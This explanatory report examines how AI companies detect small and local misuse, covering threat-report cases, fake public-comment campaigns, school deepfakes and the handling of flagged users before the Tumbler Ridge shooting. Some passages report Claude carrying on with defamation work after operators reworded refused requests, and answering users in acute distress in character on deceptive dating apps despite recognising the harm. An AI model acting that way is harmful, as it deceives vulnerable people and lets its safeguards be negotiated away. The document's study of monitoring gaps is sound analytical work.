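People in schools and religious groups can be hard to protect even when they write in ordinary English. If pupils use an invented nickname to torment one girl, a detector may not link their messages to her. A rumour that a man attended another faith's service may seem harmless to a reviewer but lead his family to reject him. Dividing staff by country doesn't solve this, since companies are unlikely to employ an expert on a single school.

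Research on different English-speaking communities mostly concerns false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which models labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. They also cite a test in which four detectors correctly passed only about 18–40% of harmless uses of slurs that a group had reclaimed. There is less evidence about missed abuse, but Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a detector trained on those annotators' labels could learn to miss it.

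Evidence is scarcest for the harms that most resemble the water letter. Sabadin and colleagues found no public test, in any language, that pairs grooming, coercion or scam messages with harmless ones that look the same. They suggest training detectors to recognize what a message does, such as asking for secrecy or demanding money, because this varies less between communities than vocabulary does. Nobody has tested whether that would narrow the gaps, and it wouldn't distinguish identical messages sent for different reasons. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" may come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise.

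## What do AI companies' threat reports show about small and local operations?

AI companies do find some misuse by lone operators who target a single country. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes about 40 cases. In two of them, a lone operator wrote political content for an audience in their own country, Bangladesh in one case and Kenya in the other.

The Bangladeshi operator, based in Gaibandha District, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A program named "fake_news_3.py" had Claude write Bengali content in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic attributes at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts to the operation. That is about 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account.

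The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its rivals of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator meant them for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, watched by rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels about Bangladesh but found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

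Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations, despite its language and rural audience. But the operator had made it unusually easy to recognize by naming a program after fake news and using the same term for the output in notes. Without those labels, a reviewer would have had to know which events in Bangladesh were real.

The Kenyan operator used a single account over several sessions, which makes this one of the smallest cases in the report. Claude wrote tweets in batches of exactly 50, following instructions to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands.

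A tip from OpenAI about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to investigate and ban the account. The word "recidivist" suggests that OpenAI had already banned someone involved. Anthropic's own systems may have missed the account, or they may have flagged it earlier without anyone acting on the flag.

### Large operations behind a single account

An operation that looks small in an AI company's records can be large elsewhere. Anthropic banned one Claude account that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, had used to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. The platform controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X and ran a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". It also held census data and millions of voter records, so that clients could target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies on the sensitive subjects of race, religion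 and royalty.

The company sold access to the platform as a service. One request was for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. The operators also fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some of this work, including a document it identified as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on.

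Anthropic's internal detections picked up the account even though its target was local. But building such a platform takes long sessions with Claude, which in this case included code for managing fake accounts and requests for defamatory material. Someone who wants a single false story about a neighbour leaves much less evidence to detect.

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covered all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, it could recognize a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who used encryption, infer secret meetings and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, the dossier component stopped requiring a warrant.

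Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban ended only the development work, because the system runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local AI model. The timing of a ban matters more in a case like this than in a propaganda campaign, because a surveillance system needs Claude only while someone is building it. A propaganda campaign needs new content every day, so even a late ban prevents the rest of it.

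A network of about 70 fake news websites also depended on one Claude account, but its size outside the platform helped to expose it. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms for audiences on six continents and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, adjusting the tone for each region. The sites also shared a hosting setup, which let investigators connect them to one operator.

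Neither clue would exist for someone who ran a single fake local newspaper, because there would be no other sites to compare it with. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so even for this network, at least eleven weeks passed between the matching articles and the ban.

### Deception that the messages don't show

Scammers sometimes describe their crimes to the AI they are using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case called "Date Bait", in which a group, very likely in Cambodia, targeted young men in Indonesia. The group used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer account. Its social media ads for a fake dating service, Klub Romantis, led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent each man to Telegram, where a "mentor" eventually pressed him to pay for increasingly expensive "missions",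 such as a hotel deposit.

OpenAI estimates that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their requests left little doubt about their purpose. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the group hoped to take in the final payment. They also used it to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

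The conversations on the deceptive dating apps revealed far less about the operation. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The operators mixed in real people, about one for every three personas, to handle video calls and other tasks that Claude couldn't do. Users had to pay once they used up their message allowance, but neither the payments nor the false promise of human matches appeared in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

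The same deception would be harder to find on a small scale, because the messages would look just as innocent and there would be far fewer of them. The apps' traffic averaged roughly 500 messages per persona, or 36 a day, which a lone fraudster with one persona could send from an ordinary subscription.

Organizations are also more likely than individuals to reveal what they are doing, because they have to give instructions and report results. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to help evade trade controls on European goods. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane on its own, but the manager also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the evasion. A person who works alone doesn't need to write such briefings, although the Bangladeshi operator did write revealing notes.

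### What led to the discoveries

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations in a month, then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The September 2026 report describes a Chinese police academy student who used Claude to name ten private citizens as targets for "control", which can mean close monitoring or coercive questioning. The table below also lists three influence operations discussed later in this section.

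| Case | Reported by | Operator | AI accounts | Known duration | Reach | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False stories for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | One person | 29 | Not given | Category Three | Internal investigations |
| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | One person | 1 | Several sessions | Category One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Ten citizens in China | Anthropic | One student | 1 | Not given | 10 people | Not given |
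| Phone surveillance in Mali | Anthropic | One consultant | 1 | Not given | About 25 million SIM cards | Not given |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Anthropic | Technology company | 1 | Not given | Category Two | Internal detections |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Russian state-aligned group | 1 | Not given | Category Four | Tip from investigators |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Advertising agency | 1 | At least 11 weeks | Category Two | Investigations in the region, matching articles |
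| Dating apps for US users | Anthropic | App studio | Many | Two weeks observed | At least 25,000 people | Not given |
| Data theft and extortion | Anthropic | One criminal | Not given | A month | At least 17 organizations | Not given |
| "Date Bait", Indonesia | OpenAI | Scam centre | A cluster, plus one API customer | Not given | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Not given |
| "No Bell", several African countries | OpenAI | One user with a manager | 1 | Not given | Category Four | Lead from Meta |
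| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | OpenAI | Groups in several countries | Several | At least three weeks | Category Four | Not given |

The categories are steps on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. Sorted by the size of the operation and its target, the cases look like this:

| | Local target | Wide target |
|---|---|---|
| **Small operation** | Bangladesh, Kenya, Mali, ten citizens in China | Data extortion, "No Bell" |
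| **Large operation** | Malaysia, Central African Republic, "Date Bait", "Trolling Stone" | Fake news sites, dating apps |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Bangladeshi operation involved few people and small batches of text, but 29 accounts is a lot for one person. The Malian system is local only in that it covered one country. Nearly all the small operations also produced content in bulk or affected many victims. The case of the ten Chinese citizens comes closest to a private threat against a few people, but the user belonged to a police institution, and Anthropic had linked the account to two others engaged in similar surveillance.

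Outside information led AI companies to several of the operations that used only one AI account. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write scripts and posts for a local radio station, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic. In "No Bell", one ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics under the name of an apparently invented academic. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook Pages that carried some of the content.

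Finding single-account operations may depend more on tips than finding others does, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, five of which used one Claude account. Tips led to the discovery of two of those five and, as far as the report shows, none of the four that used several accounts. If two of the nine cases were picked at random, both would be single-account operations 28% of the time.

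The companies are also vague about how they found these operations. Anthropic credits "internal investigations" for Bangladesh and several other cases, but its internal investigation in the Kenya case started with a tip. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase whether a classifier flagged something, an analyst noticed a pattern or someone outside the company alerted it. For Mali and "Date Bait", the companies don't say how they found the operations at all.

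Information about timing is just as scarce. To judge whether slow misuse goes undetected for longer, a reader would need to know when each operation began and when the company first noticed it. Most cases in the table lack both dates.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US research organization. Its six categories describe how far content has travelled:

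- **One:** The content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own audience, or it spreads beyond one community on a single platform.
- **Three:** It appears on several platforms and spreads on more than one of them.
- **Four:** Mainstream media carry it.
- **Five:** Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
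- **Six:** It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The Kenyan posts rated One because Anthropic found that they hadn't reached real people beyond fake accounts and local influencers. For the first time, in October 2026, OpenAI reported operations it considers high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* attributes the two campaigns, which rated Four and Five, to Russia and Iran.

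An operation can be rated in a high category without a large audience. In the "Trolling Stone" operation, people in several countries used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some of them flooded the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* with complaints about its coverage of him. The operation's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

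An operation can also rate low while putting people in serious danger. Anthropic linked one such operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitated his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. The operators also analyzed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation rated Two because its content had spread only through the group's own media and accounts. Yet someone in Iran who confided in the fake activist could be in danger even if nobody else read the conversation.

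The scale gives even less weight to harm inside a small community. Suppose a false rumour in a village group chat persuades all 300 members to shun one family. The rumour would rate One if it never left the chat, unless it called for violence or led to some concrete action. An article planted in a regional newspaper would rate Four even if only 30 people read it.

The scale is a reasonable way to compare influence operations, since investigators can see where a post has spread much more easily than whether anyone believed it. Neither company uses it for scams or surveillance in these reports, or says that it uses the categories to decide which cases to pursue. But a low rating shouldn't reassure anyone about a local case, and if managers used the scale to set priorities, they would tend to put the village rumour last.

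Ratings also depend on what investigators can trace outside the AI company's own service. Anthropic couldn't identify every channel that used the Bangladeshi stories, and it can't see conversations in a private chat. In the Russian operation in Latin America, much of the published material wasn't AI-generated. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how a fake research centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and who wrote much of the material themselves.

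### How cases get into a report

The companies publish a small selection of the cases they find, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ones it publishes aren't typical. The number of appeals it receives shows that it bans far more accounts than it writes about. Its September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. The report has no chapter on stalking, harassment or threats between private people, and its surveillance chapter deals with governments, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors.

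Threat reports can include cases that did little harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is devoted to two clusters of accounts, probably in China, whose posts received little or no visible engagement. The first cluster blamed data centres for high electricity prices, and the second criticized US technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI also connected the second cluster to false claims that hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. The company rated the activity Category One but considered it significant for what it revealed about Chinese operators' intentions. A private dispute with equally little reach would be unlikely to get its own report.

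The companies' investigations also favour repeated activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This helps investigators avoid judging people on one ambiguous prompt, but it makes a one-off request less likely to become a published case.

Even a much larger set of cases can leave out brief misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. They were a subset of those banned, chosen because there was enough detail to match each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

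That rule suits a study of techniques, but it over-represents users who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them. The median account used 16 techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that even the least skilled users averaged about 16. Someone who asked for one phishing email and left might use only one or two techniques, and could easily fall outside the sample.

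Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users were "not always the loudest or the most prolific". They scored each user from 0 to 100 based on their threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so a user who had built working malware could score high before there was any known victim. The Breakout Scale, by comparison, rates operations mostly on how far they have already spread.

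The user with the maximum score, a state-sponsored espionage group, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. This is encouraging because it suggests that investigators can recognize a dangerous user without relying on the variety of techniques. But the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, so it was inconspicuous only compared with other hackers. The study has no comparable evidence about a person with one victim.

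In the same study, the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into.

Two AI companies can publish similar threat reports even if one detects far more small operations than the other. Suppose each faces 20 large operations and 1,000 small ones. The first catches 50 of the small operations, the second catches 900, and both catch most of the large ones. If each publishes only its ten most striking cases, nine large and one small, their reports will look the same, although the first company missed 950 small operations and the second missed 100. Readers would need evidence beyond the published cases to estimate how many each company missed.

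The known cases therefore show that AI companies can detect some misuse by one person or against one community, but the companies could be catching most of it or very little. The lack of any published case like the water letter is also ambiguous, since a company that found one would probably ban the writer and see no reason to publish it.

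## Which local harms were discovered by people outside the AI companies?

Residents, reporters and local officials sometimes expose local deceptions without help from an AI company. The case with the most public evidence is a 2025 campaign against clean-air rules in Southern California, although nobody has proved that the campaign used AI.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years drafting two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have required electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

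The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, while most items on its agenda attract only a handful of public comments. In June 2025, it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Neither kept the campaign secret. Klink said in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected*, that he needed "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted over half a million people in the region. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. Clevinger also contrasted his firm's personalized messages with the form letters most such platforms send.

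The district's staff had noticed strange emails. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff also examined language patterns and metadata before they contacted some of the named senders.

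They wrote to 172 people and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. The Los Angeles Times reviewed the public records and published its investigation in early 2026, well over half a year after the vote. Government Technology also ran the story, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

### What remains unproved

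Three denials out of five replies is enough to justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people whose names had been misused might be more likely to reply than others, or might delete the district's message as spam. Of the 172 people contacted, as few as 3 or as many as 170 could have sent nothing. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending an email, but the Sierra Club had supported the rules.

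The use of AI is even less certain. Clevinger told reporters that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. The emails' varied wording fits either account, because ordinary software can produce thousands of different letters by combining prewritten paragraphs. The district did not conclude that AI had written them. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* calls all 20,000 comments "AI-generated", which goes beyond the public evidence.

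It's also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but he is a consultant who said so in a sponsored article, and he had an obvious reason to make that claim. The board was under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so even a modest effect could have mattered.

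Nobody has publicly established who paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, but this doesn't show that the utility funded the emails. In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney for a criminal investigation (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). Twenty-two state and local elected officials later backed the request. Takemura found in March that no formal investigation had begun.

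The district publishes the comment letters it receives, and a coalition that had supported the rules turned them into *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a database where residents can search for their own names. The coalition says a second firm, Swing Strategies, also submitted comments in bulk.

California has since passed a law on AI and public comment, which the governor approved on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). A California Assembly analysis explains that the bill excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" when the public takes part in government. Opponents, including the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would create barriers to participation without meaningfully addressing fraud. They have a point, because an email sent in a resident's name without her consent is equally false whether a human or an AI wrote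 it.

### Similar campaigns elsewhere

In North Carolina, two county commissioners uncovered a similar problem when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline. The supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had also helped produce that campaign.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry-backed group used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send air regulators emails about rules on gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company sent at least 85 of the emails. Chevron gave the business group behind the campaign about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the group wouldn't say what the money was for. After the wave of comments, the air district's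 staff recommended a one-year delay, but the rules stayed in place. They take effect in 2028, according to Canary Media's *Bay Area finalizes rules to boost heat-pump water heater adoption*.

In a smaller case in Ohio, dozens of comments against a proposed solar farm appeared to be fabricated, according to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026). Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the state's Power Siting Board still refused the permit because of local opposition. One person could write dozens of comments in an afternoon, so this could be a small operation with a local target. It could equally have nothing to do with AI, since no evidence has emerged that a particular tool was used.

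### Pupils in Louisiana and a principal in Maryland

AI clearly played a part in other local cases. In August 2025, girls at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, told a guidance counsellor that AI-generated nude images of them were circulating. The Associated Press reported that the pupils had shared the images on Snapchat, where messages disappear, so the adults couldn't find them and the principal doubted they existed. That same day, a 13-year-old girl attacked a boy she saw showing one of the images on the school bus. The school sent her to an alternative school for more than ten weeks. The sheriff's office later charged two boys over the images.

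The victims noticed almost immediately, but adults couldn't confirm their accounts, which caused the delay. It's unclear which tool made the images. In a similar case in New Jersey, a teenager sued the maker of an app called ClothOff in 2025, alleging that a classmate used it to turn a photo of her at 14 into a fake nude. The app's operator could presumably have seen the photo, but it has little commercial reason to look for victims because the app exists to undress people in pictures.

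In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, but many people believed the recording, and he received threats. Forensic experts who examined it for the police found signs of AI generation and editing. About three months later, police arrested the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating over school money. In April 2025, the athletic director accepted a conviction without admitting guilt and was sentenced to four months in jail.

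Police found that the athletic director had used the school's network to look up OpenAI's tools. This doesn't show that OpenAI's software made the recording, and the company had not publicly released a voice-cloning tool at the time. Whichever company cloned the voice could have had better evidence than most providers get, because its system would have received a sample of a real person's voice and a script full of slurs.

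### What outsiders can see

In each case, someone could recognize the deception because they knew a fact that was missing from the text or image and therefore unavailable to even a better classifier. The Bay Area residents knew they hadn't written to the regulators, Nastri knew he didn't oppose his own agency's rule, and the girls in Louisiana knew they had never posed for the pictures.

If CiviClick had used a commercial AI model, which it denies doing, the model's provider would have seen a business customer asking for thousands of letters about the cost of new heaters. Clio or a similar tool could easily have grouped them, since this was a large operation with a local target. But helping real residents write to their representatives is ordinary advocacy. To tell whether the letters were fraudulent, the provider would have needed to know whether each named person had agreed, and it would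 have had no record of that. It could have banned all such work, as Anthropic did with some campaign work before the 2024 elections, but a ban would also have stopped honest campaigns.

People who have the right context don't always use it. Of the 172 people the air district contacted, 167 never answered. Officials may also have good reasons not to check, because a board that receives five comments on most items has no routine for verifying 20,000. Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, a group that promotes public participation, says the problem definitely won't be fixed if it isn't addressed (Kowalski, 2026, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*).

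Outsiders also lack evidence that a provider might hold. A resident can prove that an email is false without knowing who wrote it or with what software. A provider's logs could show both, but only if someone requests them before they are deleted. Under OpenAI's usual 30-day limit, for example, API logs from the spring of 2025 would have been gone long before the Los Angeles Times published its investigation.

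### Do these cases show that monitoring failed?

None of these cases counts as a failure of centralized misuse monitoring. That would require evidence that the culprit used a model whose provider monitors its traffic, that the provider could read the relevant requests, and that the provider didn't act on them.

| Case | Was AI involved? | Tool | What the tool's provider could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
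| Southern California emails | Disputed | Unknown, if any | Many letters about heater costs |
| North Carolina emails | Unproved | Unknown, if any | Many letters about a pipeline |
| Bay Area emails | Unproved | Speak4, underlying model unknown | Letters about water heaters |
| Ohio comments | Unknown | Unknown, if any | Perhaps a few dozen comments |
| Louisiana images | Yes | Unclear | Photos of girls, on most such tools |
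| New Jersey image | Alleged | ClothOff | A photo of a 14-year-old |
| Maryland recording | Yes, according to forensic experts | Unclear | A voice sample and a script |

The comment campaigns may not have involved any AI provider that could have detected them. The harm in New Jersey came from an app built for that purpose, so better monitoring of ChatGPT or Claude would have made no difference.

These cases are also a poor sample because somebody noticed all of them, so they can't show how often such misuse goes unnoticed. The comment campaigns were unusually easy to investigate because every letter was on the public record, advocacy groups had the staff to search it, and, in Southern California, a consultant described his methods in a trade magazine. The fake water-company letter sent to pensioners has none of these advantages. If the pensioners pay, there may be no complaint and no reporter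 to connect their losses.

Even an accurate count of the cases that outsiders discover would be weak evidence of how well AI companies stop misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders notice 2% of the harms that get past a company's monitoring. They would find about two cases whether the company stopped 900 of 1,000 attempted harms or only 11 of 111.

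## What happens to a small case after it is flagged?

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The victims were two members of her family and five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

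A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that first decision, because the existing one had already flagged the account for human review. The reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules, which is enough for a ban, and whether she was dangerous enough to refer to the police, which takes much stronger evidence.

### OpenAI's reasons for not calling the police

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister just over two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold at the time. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack someone without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account.

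O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If the criteria took effect before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to the June account, which its staff had already read. She didn't say when the criteria changed or mention rechecking old cases.

She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to flag violence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

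Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff disagreed at the time about whether to call the police. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

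Victims and their families are also suing OpenAI in California. In September 2026, the company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On December 3, a federal judge refused to keep all of the shooter's chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

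### One victim's report

Jane Doe, a San Francisco woman suing under a pseudonym, alleges that OpenAI also mishandled a flagged user who was stalking her. The allegations come from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed in April. Doe hadn't seen the man's chat logs when she sued. She relied mainly on messages and ChatGPT-written reports that he had sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her. She alleges the following sequence:

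- **August 28, 2025:** OpenAI closed her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day.
- **August 29:** A member of the safety team reviewed the account, and OpenAI restored it with an apology for the mistake.
- **The following days:** He emailed OpenAI a link to a ChatGPT-written report that scored Doe's character and gave her full name. Staff replied only about his trouble logging in to his paid subscription.
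- **November 13:** Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker, gave his name and email address, and asked for a permanent ban. Support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling" the next day, but she heard nothing more.
- **January 2026:** After he had made increasingly explicit threats against Doe, police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

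The November report is the strongest part of Doe's case. She knew which AI tool the man was using, found the right company and identified the account, which most victims would not manage to do. OpenAI's rules already prohibited harassment, so it didn't have to predict violence to act on her report. Better channels for victims will achieve little if nobody follows up on their reports.

Doe's criticism of the August decision is less well supported. Edelson PC says the account that the reviewer restored contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows of those titles from a screenshot that the man sent her about four weeks after the decision, so the reviewer may never have seen them. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The man believed he had a cure for sleep apnea, and one of his files was about mothers' sleep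 apnea suffocating babies in the womb.

The flag's category may have mattered too. A reviewer checking for mass-casualty weapons could correctly conclude that the man wasn't making any and still miss the stalking because the flag was for something else. The public record doesn't show what triggered the flag or what the reviewer read.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the company dated the suspension to April 8, 2026, when it was "first informed of the situation". That seems to conflict with Doe's report five months earlier, unless "the situation" meant the court order that day to release the man from custody.

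On April 13, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI had agreed to locking the account but opposed her other requests, including one that it tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that the man wasn't a party to the case and so couldn't defend his right to free speech.

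### What moving the threshold does

A referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which a company tells the police about a user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers read 10,000 flagged conversations about violence in a year, each from a different user, and that 28 of those users will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. Suppose also that explicit plans indicate danger better than vague threats do, but far from perfectly.

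| What the company refers | Users referred | Future attackers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit plans only | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Also serious but incomplete signs | 1,000 | 19 | 981 |
| Every alarming conversation | 10,000 | 28 | 9,972 |

Lowering the threshold by one step adds nine true warnings and 891 reports about people who wouldn't have attacked anyone, or 99 mistaken reports for each true warning. The next step also adds nine true warnings, but with 999 mistaken reports for each. OpenAI's decision to stop expecting a target, means and timing resembles the first step. The mental health experts it now consults on difficult cases could reduce the number of mistaken reports per true warning if they are better at judging which incomplete signs are dangerous.

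Some people in the last column may still need help, or may have committed a crime by making the threat. For others, a report could send armed police to their door over a short story or something they wrote in anger.

A Florida case shows that it can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a report was necessary. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), a woman allegedly threatened in a conversation with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic's human reviewers reported her, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Because the police intervened, nobody can observe whether she would have attacked or was venting in what she regarded as a diary.

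### The published criteria

In April 2026, OpenAI described two stages of human review. If the staff who first assess a flagged account see signs of potentially serious real-world harm, they escalate it for a deeper investigation, in which reviewers assess the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It hasn't published the criteria, so an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI would refer a given conversation to the police.

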